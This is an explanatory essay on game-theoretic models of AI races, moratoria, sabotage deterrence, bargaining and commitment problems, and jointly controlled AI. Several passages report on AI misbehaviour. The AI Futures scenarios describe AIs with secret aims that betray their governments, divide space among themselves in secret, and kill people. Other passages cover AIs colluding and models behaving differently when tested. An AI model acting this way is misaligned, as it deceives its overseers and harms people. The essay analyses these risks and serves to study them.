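Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. One of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but cutting safety improves its chances as much as it would with fewer teams. Extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

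Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge. Merging would also reduce the number of teams.

More surprisingly, knowledge can make the winner less safe. With enmity at 1, a leader that knows it is only 0.3 ahead lowers its safety to 0.3. The runner-up would then have to give up all its precautions just to catch up, so it doesn't try. The winner is therefore more dangerous when its lead is narrow. Teams that know nothing can't react to a narrow lead, so they choose a safety level that suits the average race.

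In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to this ignorance, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build powerful AI. Public rankings have since put the leading companies much nearer the last column. But the model lets each team choose its level of safety only once. In a longer race, knowing about a rival can also help owners hold back.

### When it pays to pause

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all economically important work. Critics answered that a state that stopped would fall behind. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that shortly after the statement, the head of the Chinese company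 Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examined whether racing is in a state's interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, but the paper gives all its equations, so readers can check the result.

Two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state creates no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, whichever of them causes it, and *C* can exceed 1.

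The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states, *Δ*, and on uncertainty about the technology, *σ*. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)). A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. If the states are equally capable and *σ* is 0.1, the racing state wins about 82% of the time.

The table shows the payoffs for two equal states with *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and *C* = 3, with A's first.

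| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **A races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

A does better to match B, whether B pauses or races, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Both states prefer mutual pausing, and each only has to believe that the other will pause to do so itself. The game is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, and a forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, makes the same point about the real race.

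A different *C* produces a different game. If *C* is 1, a state that races against a pausing rival gets 0.57 instead of 0.50, so both race, and this time it is a prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is 10, pausing is slightly better even against a rival that races. To find where the changes happen, let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses when

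*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

and the better reply to a rival that races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

For the two equal states, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues call the game "Preemption" below the lower threshold, "Trust" between the two, and "Safe Harmony" above the higher one.

A fourth game, "Subversion", can arise when one state is ahead. If the gap is 0.2 and *C* is still 3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it is likely to win anyway. The follower then races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A moratorium can therefore fail even when the stronger state wants it.

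A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology helps too, because giving up safety is then less likely to decide who wins. If *σ* doubles to 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The model assumes a favorable kind of pause. Two equal states that pause still each have a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and whichever does so builds it without risk, so the pause is really a slow, safe race. If the extra time did not make superintelligence safe, a pause would be worth less than the table shows.

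Roussel and colleagues list other assumptions that could break the result if they are false. More than two states may be able to race, and the loser may go on to build its own superintelligence, perhaps less carefully. The two governments may also disagree about *C*. A president who faces an election within four years may not choose what is best for the country in the long run. Even if both states want a moratorium, they may be unable to check that the other is keeping to it.

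*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already described the race as a trust dilemma. The usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman replied that, on the same assumptions, a race could provoke a war between great powers, since a rival that puts survival first has a strong reason to stop the leader.

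### Rivals that can see each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop their capability at any time, anywhere from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows.

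Suppose that two firms' profits would grow by 30% a year if both raced, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. If the firms kept pace with safety research instead, their profits would grow by about 15% a year. Racing adds about 15 points of growth, so it is worse for both firms if it also adds a yearly disaster risk of more than about 15%. But firms won't always choose what is better for both. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only equilibrium at low risk and restraint is the only one at high risk. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but never completely removes the racing equilibrium.

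Knowledge of a rival's progress has the opposite effect here to the one in the 2013 model. Knowing that a rival is close is a reason to take risks in a single round, but over a longer race it also lets a firm respond quickly if the other breaks its word. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Real AI companies keep their best models private for months, so this result weakens the case for restraint.

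A firm may also hold back too little because it counts only its own losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies as AI goes from automating engineering to surpassing the best scientists. When the companies race, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to suit all three, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not estimates of the real danger.

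In Gan's model, speed helps a company win the prize, but the company bears only a third of the harm from the risk it adds. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the common limit. Devoting more computing power to safety without slowing down also does little. If every company had to devote 25%, the risk would still be 53.6%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in this model it does not slow the race.

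Gan also found that the companies would slow to the common pace without any rule if they all published their findings at once, because nobody could then get ahead and there would be no prize to race for. Bostrom had worried that openness would tighten a race by narrowing the gaps between competitors. Both can be right, because openness ends the race only if it keeps the companies level. If it leaves a small gap that a careless team can close, the race becomes fiercer. Real releases are late and incomplete, which is closer to Bostrom's case.

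### Defeat, war and loss of control

States can also fight each other, which the models of racing companies leave out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China, including a win by the other side and war. A race would push armed forces to automate, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. And a state that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack before it was too late.

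The third danger is that people lose control of the AI, in which case neither country wins. Rendall and colleagues consider this danger the new one, because earlier arms races did not produce weapons with their own goals.

The fear that the other side will win is also the usual argument for racing. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke it into starting one. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. That last point is weaker since the United States tightened its chip rules in autumn 2026. China's public conduct is also only limited evidence of whether it has a secret programme.

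The same paper gives reasons why advanced AI might make cooperation easier. AI could help inspectors monitor arms control agreements. It might be less prone than people to the emotions and misjudgements that turn a crisis into a war. Faster economic growth could leave countries with less to fight over. AI might also let governments make promises they can't later break, although they could use that ability to make threats more frightening too.

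Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share safety research even without an agreement, since no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because a method that makes an AI follow orders more reliably also makes it more useful to a hostile government.

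### The threat of sabotage

Rivals who don't trust each other to hold back might threaten to attack each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state saw a rival about to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI, it would disable the rival's project. It would start with covert sabotage, and could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Since each state would expect this, neither would try for dominance.

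Under MAIM, each side threatens to act first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM's main attraction is that it would slow both sides. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) contrasts this with an ordinary race, in which each side tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

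The threat works only if states can tell what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and American officials mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. Such mistakes become likely when there are many sites to watch. If each of 20 data centres had a 5% chance a year of causing a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one in any given year. Spies may also miss a real breakthrough, especially one that comes from a better algorithm rather than more chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost much less than its American competitors. Spying can also worsen relations, because a state that watches a rival's laboratory may steal its methods.

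A second difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the trigger should be thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is very late and that a state can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic supports the objection, since a foreign government could not have pointed to a single day when a line was crossed. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power.

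Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter rivals without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect fully automated research to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

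The third objection concerns escalation. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, because developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. In war games that its analyst had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on. Researchers at RAND point out that a state that gives up its project voluntarily loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well try. To deter such a state, a threat would have to include harm beyond the project, which makes war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if developers learn to protect their projects from covert sabotage, only the threat of open attack will remain.

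Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would bring these dangers even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Agreed warnings and inspections would at least make the response more predictable. This argument supports the warnings and inspections well, but gives less reason to rely on sabotage, which hasn't been shown to stop a determined state.

Other analysts want to make coming second less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's lead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, both proposals reduce *W*, so states would be willing to pause over a less terrible catastrophe.

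### Why the models disagree

The 2013 model and the moratorium model are more alike than their conclusions suggest. A team that loses without a disaster gets 1 − *e* in the 2013 model, and a state that does so gets 1 − *W* in the moratorium model, so enmity and the winner's advantage play the same role. The important difference is the value of a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set it at 0, so a team with maximum enmity is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

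If a disaster has a payoff of −*C* in the 2013 model, as it does in the moratorium model, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of *µ*(1 + *C*)/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. When *C* is 1, the two bitter enemies from the first example choose total safety, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero, even though they feel the same as before about winning and losing.

The importance of trust depends on the same comparison between the prize and the disaster. For the two equal states, trust matters only when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, and above it, a state would pause even if certain that its rival was racing. Fudenberg and Koh's three levels of risk follow the same pattern in a race with many moves.

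Restraint depends on how leaders see the prize and the danger, and the evidence on this is mixed. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. The poll and the declaration show that concern has spread, but not that governments fear a catastrophe several times as much as they want to win. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. A leader who believes that, and thinks the risk of losing control is small, has little reason to stop even if the other side already has.

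## Bargains between rivals and jointly controlled machines, from 2017

Even owners who care only about winning have a reason to bargain, because fighting destroys part of what they want to win. If they could rely on their bargains, they could live in peace despite their conflicting aims. Since 2017, researchers have asked whether one machine could serve several owners and whether machines might keep promises that people can't. Much of this work builds on an older theory of why states go to war.

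### What both sides lose by fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked what stops sensible leaders from reaching a bargain instead of going to war. Both sides know beforehand that war is expensive, and they could avoid the expense by agreeing to whatever result the war would produce.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. The range is 20 wide because the war would cost the two sides 20 in total.

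A side that dreads war can expect worse terms. If the harm to A from fighting would be 40 instead of 10, perhaps because its voters won't tolerate casualties, war is worth only 20 to A. The range then runs from 20 to 70. A peaceful deal is easier to find, but B can push for one that leaves A with much less.

Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne that two princes claim. Fearon thought this seldom explains a war, since states can pay each other or trade one issue for another. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than war. But if A lost the draw, it would have nothing and would prefer to fight, since war would still be worth 50 to it. The lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Robert Powell (2006), another political scientist,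 concluded that disputes over indivisible prizes are really problems of commitment.

### Promises that the stronger side won't keep

In a commitment problem, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would later have a reason to break it. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war now keeps it for both. If A has a 60% chance of winning now and loses 10 by fighting, war is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A. But B's technology is improving faster, and by the second period A's chance of winning will have fallen to 10%. War would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to A, so B could keep the whole prize without fear of attack. The most A can get from peace is therefore the whole prize in the first period. That is worth 100, less than the 110 A expects from war, so A attacks now.

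This leaves both sides worse off. If B could bind itself to give A 100 now and 20 later, A would get 120 instead of 110, and B would get 80 instead of the 70 it expects from war. B would gladly promise the 20, but it would have no reason to hand it over when the time came, and A can see this in advance.

A slower change would be less dangerous. If A's chance fell only to 30%, a war in the second period would still be worth 20 to A, so B would have to give A at least that much. Peace could then give A 120. With these numbers, peace fails only if A's chance falls below 20%.

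Rapid progress in AI could cause just such a sudden change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. In a scenario that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* calls speculative, the first project might quickly build an army, disarm every other state without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. If this is even roughly right, the winner could choose to share its power but nobody could force it to, so rivals would have little reason to trust promises made before the race ended.

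### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon's other main cause of war is private information. Suppose A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, as before, but B puts its own chance at 65%. War would cost each side 10, so A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 55, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

The two sides could compare what they know, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. For example, if a state's AI has found a flaw in a rival's air defences, the state can't demonstrate this without giving the rival a chance to repair it.

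Secrecy of this kind may have contributed to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, which Japan won. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish, who wrote that many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, possibly because it had deliberately hidden its strength. Britain, Japan's ally, had known much more about what Japanese forces could do.

### Programs that read each other's code

Machines might be able to make promises in a way that people can't. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used the fact that a program is both instructions and a text that other programs can read. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the underlying idea to a 1988 paper.

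Return to the two companies that can share or hide the security flaws they find. They get 3 points each if both share and 1 each if both hide, and a company that hides while the other shares gets 5. This time they play only once, and each submits a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. Suppose both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, hide.*

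Both programs share, and each company gets 3 points. If B submitted a different program, A's program would hide and B would get at most 1. Neither company can gain by switching programs, so sharing is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once and no court can enforce an agreement.

Tennenholtz also proved that suitable programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if everyone else tried to hurt it, which in this game is 1 point. Some of these outcomes are very unfair. Suppose the agreed program makes A hide half the time and B always share. A then averages 4 points and B averages 1.5. B may resent this, but it would get at most 1 if it submitted a different program. Mutual hiding also remains an equilibrium. Like repetition, reading each other's code therefore makes good deals possible but doesn't determine which deal the owners choose.

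The original program is also fragile. If one company's programmer adds a blank line, the two texts are no longer identical and both programs hide. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple version. With a small probability, say 5%, the program shares straight away. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it, and does the same.

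When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another inside it, but every layer has a 5% chance of ending the chain by sharing. The chain ends after 20 layers on average, and every layer above then copies the decision to share. A program that always hides would get 5 points in 5% of cases and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1.2, so an owner would not gain by submitting one. The two programs no longer have to be identical, as long as they behave the same way.

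Real owners would find this much harder. Tennenholtz assumed that both programs run on a shared computer, but rival companies and states have their own computers and could show one program while running another. A large AI model also consists of billions of numbers rather than rules that anyone can read. An owner could let its rival test a copy, but the model might behave differently in a test than in a crisis, and the rival could keep the copy.

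### Threats made early

A machine that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Suppose each owner in the one-period dispute can either let its machine bargain flexibly or build it to refuse any deal below a fixed demand, which is 65 for A and 45 for B. The table shows each side's result, with A's first.

| | B is flexible | B demands 45 |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
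| **A demands 65** | 65, 35 | War: 50, 30 |

If B has already fixed its demand, A does better to accept 55 than to fight, and B likewise does better to accept 35 if A has moved first. Each owner therefore wants to commit before the other, and both may rush to do so at the same time. Their demands would then add up to 110 and they would go to war, although every other result in the table is better for both.

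Being able to read the other side's code doesn't solve this. If A's machine always reads B's program before deciding, B can exploit that by writing the demand into the program. This wouldn't work on a machine that never read B's program, so an owner might have a reason to build one.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining could fail even between superintelligent systems that serve their owners faithfully, and that AI developers may be well placed to prevent this. The developers might agree in advance on what their machines will treat as a fair deal. But the choice of fairness rule affects who gains. An equal split of the prize gives A 50, which is no better than war, while an equal split of the savings from avoiding war gives it 60. The developers would therefore have to bargain over the rule first, though they could do so before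 a crisis.

AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026) illustrates how threats can also favour the more ruthless side. An AI called Elara-3 serves the United States, while two others secretly pursue their own aims. Those two would probably lose a war, but they have prepared terrible weapons. They end up with three-quarters of outer space, while Elara-3 gets a quarter for America and its allies and keeps control of the Earth. The weaker AIs get so much because Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything. This is the same effect as when A's cost of war rose from 10 to 40. The scenario is fiction and can't show how likely such a deal is, but Fearon's model is a good reason to take the mechanism seriously.

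### Merging two machines into one

If promises between separate machines are unreliable, the machines could merge instead. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai, a computer engineer, compared this choice with that of two companies. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and guess what the other side knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company works for its owners rather than for themselves. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for two AIs, which could create a third to pursue the aims of both.

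Dai developed the idea of merging AIs in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). If two AIs each have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, the merged AI could add their scores, using agreed weights, and aim for the highest total. Hanson had hoped that people could live safely among far more capable machines because the machines would need laws to keep peace among themselves, and the same laws would protect people, much as a country's laws protect the savings of people who retire there. Dai replied that machines that can merge do not need those laws.

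Dai also warned that merging might put safer machines at a disadvantage. An AI that lets people correct it or switch it off could not easily merge with one that doesn't. If merging made AIs more competitive, owners would be under pressure to give up that control.

All of this assumes that the AIs have utility functions they can find and combine. Today's systems don't contain an explicit utility function, and nobody knows whether later ones will. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, another post by Dai from 2019, describes a way to unite the machines that doesn't depend on this. Copies of a single AI, all loyal to one person, could run a much larger part of the economy than any company can today. One owner's control would expand without any bargain between rivals.

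*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how a merger between two countries that distrust each other might work. The strongest American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which will carry out a treaty between them. It gradually takes over the computers of both countries while each side checks that the other is handing over its computers at the same rate.

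The gradual handover is meant to make trust unnecessary. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power and has handed over 30. If one of them breaks the treaty, it has 70 units against 130, made up of the 30 it handed over and the other country's 100. When both have handed over 90, a country that cheats has 10 units against 190. If the outcome depends on computing power, cheating gets less attractive with every step.

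The protection is weaker if the countries are unequal. If one has 100 units and the other 50, the stronger could still cheat and win at any point before it had handed over a quarter of its computers. The weaker country would have to accept that risk or insist that the stronger hand over the first quarter all at once.

Hidden computers are a more serious difficulty. A country that has handed over 30 of its 100 declared units but kept another 80 secret has 150 units against 130. In *AI 2027*, once Consensus-1 runs most of a country's infrastructure, it will hunt for hidden data centres there. That would be a strong deterrent late in the handover but a weak one at the start. Hidden copies of an AI are even harder to find, because the files of a large model fit on a few disks. A government could surrender every declared computer and keep its old AI in a safe. But it would need a lot of chips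 to use that copy against the treaty, so inspectors would do better to look for chips.

### Deals that leave people out

In *AI 2027* the merger succeeds, but both AIs have secretly acquired aims their owners never chose. The treaty they write into their successor, Consensus-1, is a compromise between those aims, and Consensus-1 kills almost everyone once it no longer needs people. The scenario depends on AIs being able to give a successor exactly the aims they want, which the people in the story failed to do with their own AIs.

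The 2026 scenario is less bleak, but it has the same weakness. Governments sign what they believe is a narrow arms control treaty, but the AIs have also written their secret division of space into it, and only a few people in the American government know. Deep-2, the Chinese AI, has betrayed the Chinese government, which finds out too late.

European powers and the United States made a similar bargain at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. The rules helped the colonial powers avoid fighting each other, but no African ruler took part. A deal can be Pareto-optimal for its parties and still ruin people outside it, because the calculation includes only the parties' interests.

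Machines could make such a deal without bad intentions. If two trading firms' AIs agreed to stop competing for the wheat in the fungus example, both owners would gain, and the importing countries would pay more for bread.

### One machine that serves several owners

Owners could also share a machine from the start. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, both at Berkeley, asked how such a machine should act when its owners have different aims and disagree about the facts. Critch's main reason for studying this was to prevent an arms race. Two nations that can't agree on what a shared AI should do may each rush to build their own, with less time for safety. Critch and Russell also had more ordinary uses in mind, such as a security system shared by several companies.

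The economist John Harsanyi had already shown that when the owners agree about the facts, a Pareto-optimal machine gives each owner's utility a fixed weight and maximises the total. Critch and Russell showed that this does not hold when the owners' beliefs differ.

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. With fixed, equal weights, the robot cuts the cake in half and each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan, although one of them will get no cake.

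The machine multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what happened. Suppose two owners start with weights of one half. The first gave an event a probability of 0.8, the second gave it 0.4, and it happens. The products are 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If the event had not happened, the products would have been 0.1 and 0.3, and the new weights 1/4 and 3/4. When the machine evaluates what would be good for an owner, it also uses that owner's beliefs, updated with the machine's observations.

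The changes can build up quickly. If the same forecasts meet the same result five times in a row, the ratio of the first owner's weight to the second's doubles each time, and the first owner's weight reaches 97%. But an owner with a small weight does not always get a small share. The machine may still provide something the second owner badly needs if the first owner would lose little by it.

### Whether owners would accept this in advance

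Before the event, both owners have a reason to agree because each expects to get more than half the weight, though they can't both be right. The first believes there is an 80% chance that its weight will rise to 2/3 and a 20% chance that it will fall to 1/4, for an average of about 58%. The second believes there is a 60% chance that its weight will be 3/4 and a 40% chance that it will be 1/3, which also averages about 58%.

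Keeping the agreement is harder. After a few bad forecasts, an owner may find that a machine it helped to pay for mostly serves its rival. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the contract helps only if the owners remain willing to honour it after its implicit bets are settled. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Making the shared machine hard for either owner to seize could help, but it would also make the machine hard to stop if it went wrong.

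The theorem also requires that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A company that learns its rival is 90% sure of something may become less sure of its own view, which leaves less to bet on. If beliefs are secret, owners may misreport them to gain weight. An owner might also make its forecast come true. For example, a state that gains weight when a cyberattack occurs has a new reason to arrange one. Companies and governments will usually keep influencing the system after its creation, a case Critch and Russell left for later work.

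The theorem is therefore more useful for testing proposed contracts than for building a machine. It shows that a fixed division of control, such as 50% each forever, can give both owners a lower expected payoff than another contract would. States might still choose the fixed division, because they can easily check it and wouldn't lose their share after a run of bad forecasts.

### Shares in the winning company

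Rivals could share the profits of an AI developer without sharing control of every decision. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy their shares. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell.

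The main attraction of such shares is that they would make losing the race less terrible. A state that owned a fifth of the winner would get a fifth of its dividends, which reduces the winner's advantage in the models of racing. Powerful people in rival countries would also have their own money at stake. But dividends can't protect a country from an army with better machines. Bostrom accepts that China might build its own AGI even if it owned shares in American companies and trusted the United States to respect them. He expects the shares to make rival projects somewhat less urgent, and perhaps to be decisive if everybody came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

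Wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the ten shares in the third class would receive 1% of the profits but carry about 85% of the votes. Bostrom notes that the public can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, but a few holders keep the controlling stakes. A foreign investor could therefore own a large part of a leading AI developer and have almost no say in what its machines do.

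Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer than an American government project, because only 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States. Even if all Americans had an equal stake, he puts an American national project at about 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has an equal share and 1 means that one person has everything. He estimates that the world's ownership of stocks is only slightly less unequal, at between 0.90 and 0.92. People too poor to buy shares would depend on taxes, charities or their governments for any benefit.

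The host government also has a commitment problem. Foreign shareholders need its protection most when the company becomes extremely valuable, which is also when the government has most to gain by seizing it. Bostrom suggests writing the promises into laws and treaties and spreading data centres across several countries, which could seize the centres on their territory if the host broke its word. In the two-period example, A attacked because it could count on nothing in the second period. A data centre on A's territory would be enough to keep the peace if it was worth more than 10 to A and B couldn't take it or switch it off remotely.

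Bostrom says he doesn't hold the proposal with great conviction, and describes it as "basically the status quo" in a more complete form. That makes it easier to adopt than a new world organisation, but it would also leave the present owners with most of their power.

### Joint projects between governments

Governments have owned advanced technology jointly before. In 1964 the United States and other countries founded Intelsat to run a satellite network, and members voted in proportion to their investment. The American share was about 61% at first. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Joint ownership worked among countries that were already mostly friendly, but the Soviet Union didn't join until the Cold War was ending.

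A newer proposal is meant for countries that neither superpower is likely to consult. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's computing capacity for AI. It argues that mid-sized economies can't overcome this disadvantage alone and should develop advanced AI together. A group with its own AI would be harder to leave out of a deal, which would address part of the worry about third parties. But it would also add another competitor, and its members would still have to agree on what their shared machine should do.

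## What AI agents with different owners do when they meet, from 2024

The members of a shared AI project, and everyone they deal with, might leave much of their bargaining to AI agents. Since 2024, researchers have tested how such agents treat one another in games and small markets. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and gets its goal from a few written sentences.

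*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal hinder each other. Conflict means any result that isn't Pareto-optimal for agents whose goals partly differ, so it includes overfishing a lake as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually because it harms somebody outside the group.

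### A shared goal is not enough

In one example of miscoordination, two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, drove simulated cars. Researchers trained one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Both copies had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes. Copies without the extra training failed in only 2 of 40.

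These drivers shared a purpose but had incompatible habits, so harmony in the strongest sense doesn't guarantee harmony in the weakest. The researchers created the clash deliberately, and the failure rate is not an estimate of what would happen on real roads. A shared rule would also have solved the problem, which is one reason engineers want common standards for agents.

### Sharing a lake

Conflict is harder to fix because each agent can gain from it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested this with GovSim, a set of three games about shared resources. In one, agents fish in the same lake and discuss their plans between catches.

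Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's fishing doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month, which gives each of them 120 tonnes in a year. If they take 15 tonnes each in the first month, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50. The next month they can take 10 tonnes each, which empties the lake and leaves each agent with a total catch of 25 tonnes.

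The best of the 15 models in the study kept the resource going in just under 54% of games, and most models never managed it. Success depended heavily on agents talking to each other. Agents seem to fail partly because they don't work out the consequences of their choices. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a sentence used in the original experiments to warn each agent that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount. Agents that received this warning did much better.

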